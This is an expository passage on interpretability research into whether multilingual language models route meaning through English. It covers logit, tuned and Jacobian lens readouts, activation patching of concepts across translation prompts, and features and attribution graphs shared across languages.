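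Given one French opening, "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"), Llama continued with the calm water of the lake and then the sun. The middle layers decoded as "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but they did not decode as English before "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own fruit, "growing" appeared in the readout several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, which suggests that it had selected the verb's meaning in advance.

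To count such cases, Schut and colleagues had each model write 720 sentences. For every word, they gave GPT-4o a list of the English words that had appeared across the layers and asked it to find the closest match. An exact translation or a close synonym counted as routing through English. For Mandarin, this happened with 71 percent of words in Gemma, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya. Nouns and verbs often had an English precursor, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya.

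The percentages are more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates. A single match anywhere in the list is enough to count, and the instructions to GPT-4o were lenient, giving "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Schut and colleagues checked 100 of the judgments by hand but give no rate for chance matches. They also had to exclude words that Dutch or French shares with English, like "water", because a readout of such a word could be in either language.

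They suggest that broader multilingual training reduces English routing, which fits the results for Aya and Gemma. But it doesn't explain why the rates for Mixtral and Llama differ in French (63 and 57 percent) and German (71 and 58 percent), because both models trained on a lot of text in those languages.

Some readouts are also hard to interpret as steps in the model's work. While Llama wrote a harmless Dutch sentence about a woman who likes shopping and chatting with her friends, its middle layers decoded as obscene Dutch words. Across the whole experiment, the researchers counted 18 percent explicit words in Dutch and 6 percent in English. They point out that Llama's safety training did not cover Dutch. Whatever the cause, the obscene words had nothing to do with the sentence, so a word that appears in a readout may not be one the model is using.

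### Steering with English and other languages

Schut and colleagues therefore also changed the states. Like Wu's group with "Good" and "Bad", they added the difference between two states, called a steering vector, to push the output towards a topic such as love:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma v_\ell, \qquad v_\ell = h_\ell(\text{love}) - h_\ell(\text{hate})$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength. The researchers made such vectors for 72 words, using example sentences in each of the five languages, and added another vector to set the output language. A trial succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and did not stutter.

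Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal concept space, every language's vectors should work equally well. They conclude that models make their key decisions about meaning in a space close to English but handle grammatical words in the language of the prompt.

But English vectors could work better simply because they are less noisy when averaged over ten sentences. A model trained on far more English probably forms a cleaner state for an English word than for its Dutch translation. The tokeniser adds to this by splitting English words into fewer tokens. With Llama's tokeniser, the target words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and more than two in French, German and Dutch. With Mixtral's, they averaged 1.31 tokens in English and 3.52 in Mandarin. A language-neutral space with better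 English input would produce the same ranking. In Wu's experiments, English vectors were only about as effective as native ones.

Some of Schut's own evidence favours shared concepts. Topic vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of about 0.8. This is stronger evidence than a cosine of 0.8 between raw sentence states would be, because each topic vector is the difference between two states, and the subtraction removes the large component that all states share. Adding a language vector made the topic vectors even more similar, as we would expect if a state were roughly the sum of a concept vector and a language vector.

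The same picture fits their test with capital cities. They blended the state for "the capital of Canada is" with the state for its Dutch translation:

$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

If both states contain the same component for Ottawa, the blend contains all of it for any $\alpha$, and only the language component changes. Accuracy on the blends did stay between the levels for the two languages. The blends tended to produce answers in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English centre. The last layers could also cause this tendency, since many models slip into English when generating text.

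Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their results with Wendler's. A model might encode a concept in a neutral form but use an English-like form when it writes. Or the results might differ because one task uses prompts with a single correct next word and the other uses open sentences with many possible continuations.

### Decoding as English without lying among English states

Bayazit and colleagues asked whether different ways of identifying a state's language agree. They compared up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on up to 27 languages. Some of their methods decode words from a state. When the answer was known, as in translation, for each language they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer. For open text, they generated a short continuation from a middle layer, using the logit lens or the tuned lens, and identified its language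 with a separate program.

Their other method ignores words and looks only at where a state lies. For each layer, they collected states from up to 100 sentences per language and described each language's states as a cloud with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\Sigma$. The probability that a new state $h$ belongs to language $a$ is then

$$q(a) = \frac{N(h;\,\mu_a, \Sigma_a)}{\sum_m N(h;\,\mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

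where $N$ is the bell-curve density and the sum runs over all the candidate languages.

On the same hidden states, the logit lens consistently gave English much more weight than the clouds did. The gap was especially wide in Llama-3.1 between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, where many states decoded as English but lay among those of the prompt's own language. The tuned lens also favoured the prompt's language, perhaps because its training pulls every readout towards the final output, as Wendler's group had feared.

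The made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that states from French prompts have a third coordinate of about 20 and states from English prompts about -20. The state (10, 0, 20) then lies among the French ones, because distance depends on every coordinate. The logit lens still gives "flower", because a readout depends only on the coordinates used to score output words, and both rows of $U$ have a zero in the third position.

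OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English, comes close to this case. By the cloud method, its languages stayed separate through nearly all the layers, while the decoded text tended towards English. In Apertus, a much more multilingual model, decoding showed little English, and the cloud method often assigned states to a language that was neither English nor the prompt's. The contrast is less clear in Aya-23, where the cloud method also showed a temporary move towards English. The methods agreed little throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Further training to follow instructions, which often relies heavily on English examples, did not make the middle layers noticeably more English.

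Neither kind of method can settle which language a state is in, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge. Both divide probability among actual languages, with no option for "none". A language-neutral state could therefore appear as an even mixture or be assigned to the language with the widest cloud. The clouds may also reflect script or tokenisation, although the results changed little between exam questions on science and on the humanities.

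### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

Two newer methods from Anthropic read more out of the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. It replaces the tuned lens's learned guess with a measurement of cause and effect. If an experimenter nudges a middle-layer state slightly, the final states at that token and at later ones also change slightly. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each final coordinate moves for each middle one. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

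$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad P_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The readout shows the words that a state tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average over many texts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readout becomes intelligible about a third of the way through the layers, earlier than with the logit lens. According to the paper, the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer.

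Each word has its own direction in the middle layers, and researchers can swap two words by exchanging how strongly a state points along their directions. In one test, they asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The middle layers decoded as "big", "bigger", the Chinese answer 大, and the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", Claude answered 长, the Chinese for "long". The researchers infer that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language to answer in.

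The swap shows that later layers use this direction to choose a Chinese word, but not that the direction is specifically English. It gets the label "big" because, on average over the 1,000 texts, it raises the probability of that word. If most of those texts were in English, a language-neutral direction for bigness would get the same label, and swapping it would change the Chinese answer in the same way. The swap is also a single example, and the lens can label only concepts that fit in one token, which favors English.

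Another test used short Spanish passages that never named their language. Asked for a famous author in that language, Claude gave García Márquez. Replacing its English-labelled state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the answer to Victor Hugo, and changed its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour". After the swap, Claude could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence inserted into it. Results were similar across eight passages. So the state for "Spanish" matters when the model answers questions about the language, but writing Spanish depends on something else that the swap doesn't change.

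The paper also found that such word directions make up at most 10 percent of the variance in a state but have a large effect on some tasks. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its state for a concept into this readable part and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent. A defender of the concept space therefore can't dismiss the English readouts as a negligible part of the state, at least for reporting and multi-step inference.

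### Whether the English comes from the reader

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) tested how much the choice of texts matters by computing the Jacobian lens once from 100 English texts and once from 100 Chinese texts, then applying both versions to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. In Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top words for 64 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two versions based on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 percent. In a Qwen model, the English and Chinese versions disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts. For 39 of the 80 prompts, the English version gave a readout in Latin script and the Chinese version gave one in Chinese script. English and German versions also disagreed, as did English and Chinese versions of a method related to the tuned lens.

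Pushing the model's state towards the concept of bigness makes "big" more likely in an English text and 大 more likely in a Chinese one, so the average effect depends on which texts are included. So for about half of Qwen's prompts, the apparent language of the state came from the tool used to read it. This weakens any inference from the English labels in the Claude experiments, though nobody has reported the same comparison on Claude.

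The reader's contribution is even clearer in natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state $h$ in a few paragraphs and another copy to rebuild the state from the description alone. The reward was $-\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2$, which is higher when the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ is closer to the original. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

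These descriptions are in English, but that isn't evidence that the states are. Both copies were first trained on summaries that Claude had written, and the style of those summaries persisted. When the researchers translated the descriptions into French, the second copy could rebuild the states almost as well, so the information did not depend on English wording. The method also produces false details. For example, one description of a couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than single claims.

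The researchers used the reader's descriptions of the model's internal states to explain a puzzling case of language switching. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the response well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The states evidently contained information about Russian while all the text was still in English, and the reader's descriptions gave that information in English.

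Results from the plain logit lens are harder to explain away, because it uses only the model's own output matrix, with no outside texts, and its readouts change with the model's training. Bayazit and colleagues found English competitors that were strong in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. Schut and colleagues cite logit-lens work by Zhong and colleagues in which the readouts centred on Japanese for two models with extensive training in that language. So the English readouts from Llama-2 do reflect how its middle-layer states lie relative to its output words.

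### How much of "thinking in English" survives

In models that learned mostly from English, the middle-layer state for a content word tends to be closer to the English output word than to the word the model is about to write. Directions derived from English can also change what these models write in other languages. These findings support part of the claim that the middle layers can be read as English, and they match Wendler's original reading. However, there is little evidence that models compose English sentences internally. In Llama and Aya, the middle layers mostly don't show an English version of a grammatical word before the model writes it, and the state contains information about the prompt's language that doesn't appear in the readout.

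English may also dominate more in some tasks than in others. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They cut the written reasoning short at various points to see whether the model already had the answer. Their results across 11 languages suggest that the reasoning the model doesn't write out follows an English-centred pathway. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 work partly in a shared representation closest to English and partly in separate regions for each language, and that their answers diverge more between languages when they rely on the separate regions.

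The strict pivot hypothesis predicts that a model loses distinctions that English words leave out, but these readouts cannot test that prediction. Wendler and colleagues deliberately chose words with simple English equivalents. Schut's list pairs "brother" with both 哥哥 (older brother) and 弟弟 (younger brother). A model that reduced 哥哥 to "brother" would have to guess the brother's relative age when it wrote Chinese again. But if a middle layer decodes as "brother", the model may have lost that distinction or kept it in a part of the state that the lens does not decode.

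## Swapping concepts between prompts in different languages

A readout can show that a middle-layer state resembles the word "brother", but not what the later layers do with that state. Activation patching tests this by copying a state from a source prompt over one in a target prompt:

$$h_\ell^{\text{target}}(i) \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{source}}(i')$$

The remaining layers process the inserted state as they would any other. Unlike a steering vector, the inserted state has no strength for the researcher to set.

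### A book in a prompt about a lemon

Dumas and colleagues made such swaps in the smallest Llama-2, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. Each prompt gives five words with their translations and then a sixth word to translate. In their example, the source prompt asks for the Italian for the German "Buch" ("book"), and the target prompt asks for the Chinese for the French "citron" ("lemon"). The prompts differ in concept, input language and output language, so the answer reveals what came along with the copied state:

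| Concept | Answer in Italian | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Book | libro | 书 |
| Lemon | limone | 柠檬 |

They first copied the state of the last token, the quotation mark that opens the answer, one layer at a time. Across 200 prompt pairs, copying it at layers 0 to 11 made little difference, and the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 the model tended to answer "limone", and from about layer 17 on it answered "libro".

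"Limone" is informative because neither prompt asks for it. The state copied at layers 12 to 16 must already specify Italian but not yet the concept of a book, so the later layers take the concept from the target prompt and produce the Italian word for lemon. In this task, then, the model determines the output language a few layers before the concept, and the language can change while the concept stays the same. Swaps before layer 12 probably have no effect because the quotation mark's state only records that an answer belongs there. Copying states from prompts that paired random words in random languages, which made the task impossible, did no harm at those layers either.

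This sequence does not always hold. Answers like "limone" were less common in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that the two steps overlap more in those models. Dumas and colleagues also note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when they studied how models recall facts.

To make the model output the Chinese word for "book", the researchers moved the swap to the word being translated. They replaced the state at the end of "citron" with the state at the end of "Buch", at a starting layer and at every layer after it. With any starting layer up to 15, the model gave a very high probability to 书, so the swap changed the concept but kept the language. Starting after layer 15 is too late, because the prompt's last token has already taken in the concept of lemon.

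The result rules out fully separate machinery, but three other accounts all predict it: entanglement, with a separate BOOK for each language, a pivot through the English "book", and a single BOOK for all languages. Averaging the states for one concept over several languages separates the entangled account from the other two:

| Account | Copying one German state | Copying an average over languages |
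|---|---|---|
| Fully separate machinery | Fails | Fails |
| A separate concept for each language, with pairwise mappings | Gives 书 | Gives 书 less often |
| Pivot through English | Gives 书 | Gives 书 |
| Language-neutral concept space | Gives 书 | Gives 书 |

### Why averaging counts against entanglement

If the state for a concept is the sum of a concept vector $z_C$ and a language vector $z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

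$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging keeps the concept at full strength and blends only the languages. Averaging unrelated vectors would weaken all of them. For example, five vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have an average of length 0.45, and its cosine with each of the five is also 0.45. The five would also not include the French BOOK vector that a French-to-Chinese mapping needs as input.

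Dumas and colleagues used five source prompts that translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the model's internal states from these prompts and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the correct Chinese word more probable than inserting the German state alone. They plot the gain without giving a figure, but it also appeared in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and the largest Llama-2. Averaging over five different sets of example words, with German and Italian fixed, brought no gain, so the smoothing effect of averaging does not explain the result alone. They suggest that the model maps some words onto the right concept better in one language than in another, and that averaging cancels the individual mistakes, as in a majority vote.

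Chinese was both one of the five source languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained the Chinese word itself. This weakens the comparison, since it may account for some of the gain over German alone.

The averaged states also work outside translation. When the researchers inserted them into prompts that ask for a definition, the model's definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as when it was asked to define the word directly, or closer. The researchers measured closeness as similarity according to a separate language model, which is a fairly loose measure.

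These results don't show whether Llama-2 uses a concept space shared across languages or pivots through English. If it turned each of the five words into the English "book", their average would also be the English "book", and the model could still translate it.

### Moving the concept and the language separately

A hidden state contains everything the model has computed at that token, so copying all of it is imprecise. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used the same translation data but copied only the outputs of selected attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which move information between tokens in different ways. The researchers had identified one group, which they call concept induction heads, by testing which heads help a model copy a multi-token word as a unit.

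The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then gave the word from the Spanish prompt, such as "child", in Chinese. Other heads, called function vector heads, carry information about the prompt's task. When the researchers copied those heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. So the concept and the output language are carried largely by different components, which fits the sum of two vectors better than entanglement. The division isn't perfect, because in both Llama models the same head scored highest as a concept head and as a function vector head.

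### When the shared space appears during training

Dumas and colleagues studied finished models, so their work does not show whether a model shares concepts across languages from the beginning of training or learns each language separately and merges the concepts later. To find out, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, examined 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in its training on 4 trillion tokens. English made up half of the training text for the first 90 percent of training. Spanish and French each made up about 6 percent, Chinese 3 to 4 percent, Russian and Polish 2 to 3 percent, and Estonian and Finnish about 1 percent.

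Their version of the experiment is stricter. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations, including abstract and rare ones. They averaged over as many as 42 combinations of input and output language, leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt so that the average could not include the Chinese word. They also required the whole word to be right, whereas Dumas and colleagues had scored only the first token, which can be the same for "organ" and "organizer".

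For most language pairs, at every checkpoint, inserting the average produced the right word at least as often as asking the model to translate it. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts arise early and then improve. But the model's translations were easy to match at the earliest checkpoints, where much of the output was gibberish and the model tended to copy the input word instead of translating it. A better argument for early sharing comes from a control in which they inserted the state from a prompt that merely copies an English word. If EuroLLM had learned English concepts first and attached other languages later, these states should have worked much earlier than the averages did. They had a modest early lead when the answer was in English, but for answers in Chinese or Russian they did no better than the averages and sometimes worse.

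The same control provides evidence on the pivot hypothesis, that a model translates everything into English first. If it does, states taken directly from English words should work best. In EuroLLM, they did not for Chinese or Russian answers. The test is somewhat unfair to English, because it compares one language pair with an average over dozens, and averaging itself helps. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained almost entirely on English text, the English states generally did work better than the averages, especially early on. This is expected if the shared space lies closer to English in models trained on little else.

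The effect of patching depended mostly on the output language. Patching improved translation most into English, less into Chinese and least into Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. The input language mattered much less than in ordinary translation, since the swap replaces most of the information the model has computed about the input word. The last tenth of training added texts aligned across many languages rather than only with English. Ordinary translation then improved for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and exact matches under patching became more common. The training mixture also changed in other ways at that point, so the aligned texts may not be the only cause.

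### Better translations that are really different choices

Native speakers then checked the outputs for English, Chinese and part of the Russian data, and found that some of the apparent improvement was not better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" without the intervention and as "attorney" with the averaged state, which the word list counted as correct. Similarly, the translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". "Avocado" and "morning" were also valid translations. The Polish and Finnish words for "lawyer" don't also mean "avocado", so the average contains only the sense the languages share.

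Other gains came from words that look the same in two languages. When asked to translate the French "tour" into English, the model copied "tour", but with the averaged state it correctly wrote "tower". The swap corrected this copying error, but the model may already have been able to translate the word.

Because of these cases, the gain that Dumas and colleagues found from averaging across languages does not prove that the averaged concept is cleaner than one taken from a single language. They accepted any of several translations for each concept, which reduces the problem on the output side, but an ambiguous input word could still lead the model to the wrong concept. The argument against entanglement still holds, and the ambiguous words support it a little, because states from Polish, Finnish and Chinese can outweigh the avocado meaning only if the model represents "lawyer" in much the same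 way in all three languages.

When the averaged state failed, the model wrote a related word, such as "dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor" or "actress" for "actor", more often than an unrelated one. Patching from the average was less reliable for rare words, and for French and Spanish it did worse than ordinary translation. The shared concept seems to indicate the approximate meaning even when it is not precise enough to determine the exact word.

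### Word order before language

To translate a phrase, a model must determine the word order as well as the concept and the language. French puts the noun first in "la voiture verte" ("the green car"), while Dutch puts the adjective first. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether models determine word order separately. In one example, the target prompt contains a partial French translation of "I saw the green car" that stops after "la", so the next word should be "voiture" ("car"). The source prompt contains a partial Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" that stops just before "rode" ("red"). The researchers copied the last token's state from the Dutch prompt into the French one, one layer at a time.

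Llama 3 8B still favoured "voiture" (French for "car") after swaps at early layers. With swaps from layer 14 it favoured "verte" (French for "green"), from layer 17 "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and from layer 19 "rode" (Dutch for "red"). So as the swap moved to later layers, the inserted state first changed the kind of word that comes next, then its language and finally its meaning.

The researchers repeated this with 197 noun phrases in eight languages. For each model, the table gives the largest rise in probability for each kind of answer and the layer at which it occurred.

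| Model | Source word order only | Source order and language | Source order, language and concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

Two other sets of sentences varied the position of the verb and of words like "must". The changes occurred in the same order across layers in eight of the nine combinations of model and sentence type. The exception was Llama 3 on verb position, where word order and language changed at the same layer.

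The evidence for a separate word-order stage is weaker than the evidence for separating language from concept. The largest average effect is 0.10, and the effect in mGPT is close to zero. A trial with only 27 natural sentences found the sequence in mGPT and Aya Expanse but not in Llama 3. The experiment also tests only the next word, so "verte" may mean that the state encodes an adjective as the next word, without any plan for the rest of the phrase.

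In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head accounts for much of the effect. The researchers replaced its output during translation into French with its average output from another language. An average from Vietnamese, which like French puts the noun before the adjective, changed little. An average from German, which puts the adjective first, shifted the probabilities towards an adjective without making German words more likely. The shifts were small, as expected from changing one head, and weaker in Aya Expanse. The head's average outputs for languages with the same word order were no more alike than for languages with different orders. A component can therefore have the same function in several languages without producing similar outputs in them, and comparing cosine similarities would not have identified this head.

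With the logit lens, Llama 3's middle layers decoded as "apple" before the model wrote the French for "red apple", which starts with the noun, and as "red" before it wrote the German, which starts with the adjective. A model that first composed the English phrase and then translated it word by word would have "red" in both places. The English words seem to be labels for concepts the model has already put in the target language's order.

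### Beyond nouns and translation prompts

Nearly all of these results concern single words, mostly nouns. The concepts in the original experiment came from a list of 200 drawable things, such as an ant or an umbrella, and speakers of most languages need words for those. Dumas and colleagues say they did not test concepts like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Averaging can't easily test such concepts, because other languages have no equivalent words to include in the average. Averaging also discards any meaning specific to one language, as it did with the avocado. The averages would therefore look the same even if a model represented a lot of language-specific meaning alongside a shared core for each noun.

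The prompts may also encourage sharing. Five examples of translation might lead the model to set up a common code for matching words across languages, which it doesn't use when it simply writes French. The definition experiment is evidence against this, because some of its averaged states came from prompts that define words within a single language, and they worked about as well as states from translation prompts.

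Zhou and colleagues tested swaps without translation, using models that had each learned a single language. They took an English model's state for one country, rotated it to fit a German model, and substituted it for another country's state in a German sentence about capitals. The capital of the inserted country became more probable in 85 percent of cases. Across five target languages the figure was 66 to 85 percent, compared with 76 to 98 percent for states from the same model and about 50 percent for random ones. This criterion is lenient, because a capital can become more probable without becoming the model's answer. The swaps between languages inside Llama-2 needed no rotation, so they are stronger evidence that its languages share a code rather than having separate but similar ones.

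### States that the model never normally reaches

A patched model may give the expected answer through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. A network sorts states of four numbers into classes A and B. The A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two and is active only if the result is above zero. The result is zero or less for all four states, so the unit is never active. If a researcher adds the A average minus the B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5), to the first B state, the state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5), the unit's result is 0.5, and the network answers A. That answer comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in how the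 network normally recognises A, even though the intervention appears to have found how it does so.

Copying a whole state is safer than adding a difference, because the model produced the copied state itself. Only the context is unusual, as when a state from a prompt about books is placed in a prompt about lemons. An average over five languages is more doubtful, because possibly no single text would produce it.

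Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often successful interventions depend on abnormal activity in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. They reran the interventions while keeping units in later layers within the range they show on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much this weakened the decision. For copies of whole states, they found no case in which activity outside that range supplied more than a typical margin between the two possible answers. All the tasks were in English (choosing "is" or "are", choosing "he" or "she", and working out which person a sentence refers to), and the study did not test interventions that use averages over languages. When the researchers planted hidden routes in the models, the check caught 80 to 94 percent of the cases in which single units left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent of those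 in which only the combination of units was abnormal.

A hidden route is a less likely explanation for the translation swaps than for such two-way choices. With only two possible answers, a stray unit has a good chance of pushing towards the expected one. To produce the Chinese for "book", "ant" and "umbrella", a hidden route would have to connect each concept with its Chinese word. It could still be a route that ordinary translation doesn't use. The most direct evidence on that point comes from removing components instead of inserting states. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the concept heads with their averages over unrelated text, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words into English and at giving English synonyms and antonyms, but it copied text word for word as well as before.

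## Features and circuits shared across languages

Activation patching copies an entire hidden state at once. To find which parts of that state languages share, researchers break it down into features, each of which is active for one recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun or the idea of smallness. They can then trace how some features activate others and compare the resulting circuits across languages.

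### Breaking a state into features

The individual units, or coordinates, of a model's internal state are unsuitable as features because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) mention a unit in one small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have units, so they spread each concept over many units.

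A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It learns a long list of directions $v_i$ and rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for nearly every feature, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum fails to capture. In the basic version, training minimises

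$$\lVert \epsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. The autoencoder learns the features without supervision, and researchers then label each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

If a state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, an autoencoder could learn one feature for smallness, active on "small", "petit" and 小, and one more for each language. It could also learn a separate feature for each combination, such as "small in French". Suppose the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Describing the state for "petit" with a smallness feature and a French feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, while a single feature pointing along their sum adds only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). As long as the autoencoder has room for more features, training therefore favours a separate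 feature for the concept in each language, even when the model's own states share the concept completely. Language-specific features are thus weak evidence against a shared concept space, but a feature that is active for one meaning in many languages is fairly good evidence for one.

### From features to circuits

An autoencoder describes the state at one layer but not how the model computed it. A cross-layer transcoder imitates the computation itself, specifically the MLPs, which transform the state at each position. From the input $h_\ell$ to the MLP at layer $\ell$, it computes a list of feature strengths

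$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature can then contribute to the output of the MLP at its own layer and at every later one:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, put such a transcoder in place of the MLPs of one of Anthropic's models. For each prompt they added error terms that make up the difference between the imitation and the original. They copied the attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens each token draws on, from the original model and held it fixed. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another reduces to a product that Harrasse and colleagues write as

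$$a_{n \to n'} = \sum_{\ell \le s \le \ell'} f_n^{\ell \to s}\, J_s^{\ell'}\, g_{n'}^{\ell'}$$

In this formula, $f$ is what feature $n$ adds at layer $s$, $J$ describes how the network carries that addition forward to layer $\ell'$, and $g$ is the direction that activates feature $n'$. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows. Researchers prune the graph to the parts that matter most for the output. Harrasse's group kept the features that accounted for 80 percent of the effect on the next token.

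An attribution graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

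### The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese

In one published case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, was asked for the opposite of "small". The transcoder had 30 million features. Each prompt asked the question in one language and ended with an opening quotation mark, so that the next token had to be the answer.

The three graphs had the same layout. At the word for "small", early features represented its connection with size. At the quotation mark, features in the first few layers represented the language of the text, and features in the middle layers represented the request for an opposite. These antonym features helped turn "small" into "large" by influencing attention, which activated features for saying a word meaning "large". Those features and the language features together produced "large", "grand" or "大". In French, the model needed some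 extra steps at the start to combine the several tokens of "contraire" ("opposite").

If the operation, the word it applies to and the output language are separate parts, changing one should leave the other two unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues tried changing each one. To change the operation or the word, they took replacement features from an English prompt and inserted them into the computation for every language.

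| Part edited | Location | Change | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Antonym to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | Early layers, the word for "small" | Size to temperature | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | First few layers, last token | One language to another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

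Features from an English prompt can make Claude give a Chinese synonym, which is hard to reconcile with separate machinery for each language. These feature edits are also more specific than the swaps of whole states in Llama-2.

The circuits are less alike than the layout suggests, though, because the model does not rely on shared features equally in every language. Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in the parts of the graphs they call multilingual. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. At least ten features were therefore active in every language but were pruned from one or more graphs because they contributed too little to the answer. Some of that difference may come from where the pruning cut-off fell.

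For the first edit, the researchers also had to raise the synonym features to at least about four times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt before the answer changed, and they used six times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the edit acts on the same mechanism in each. But no ordinary text would put the model in such a state, so it may be reaching the answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Or the graph may have identified only some of the features that represent the operation, so that these had to be strengthened enough to outweigh the rest.

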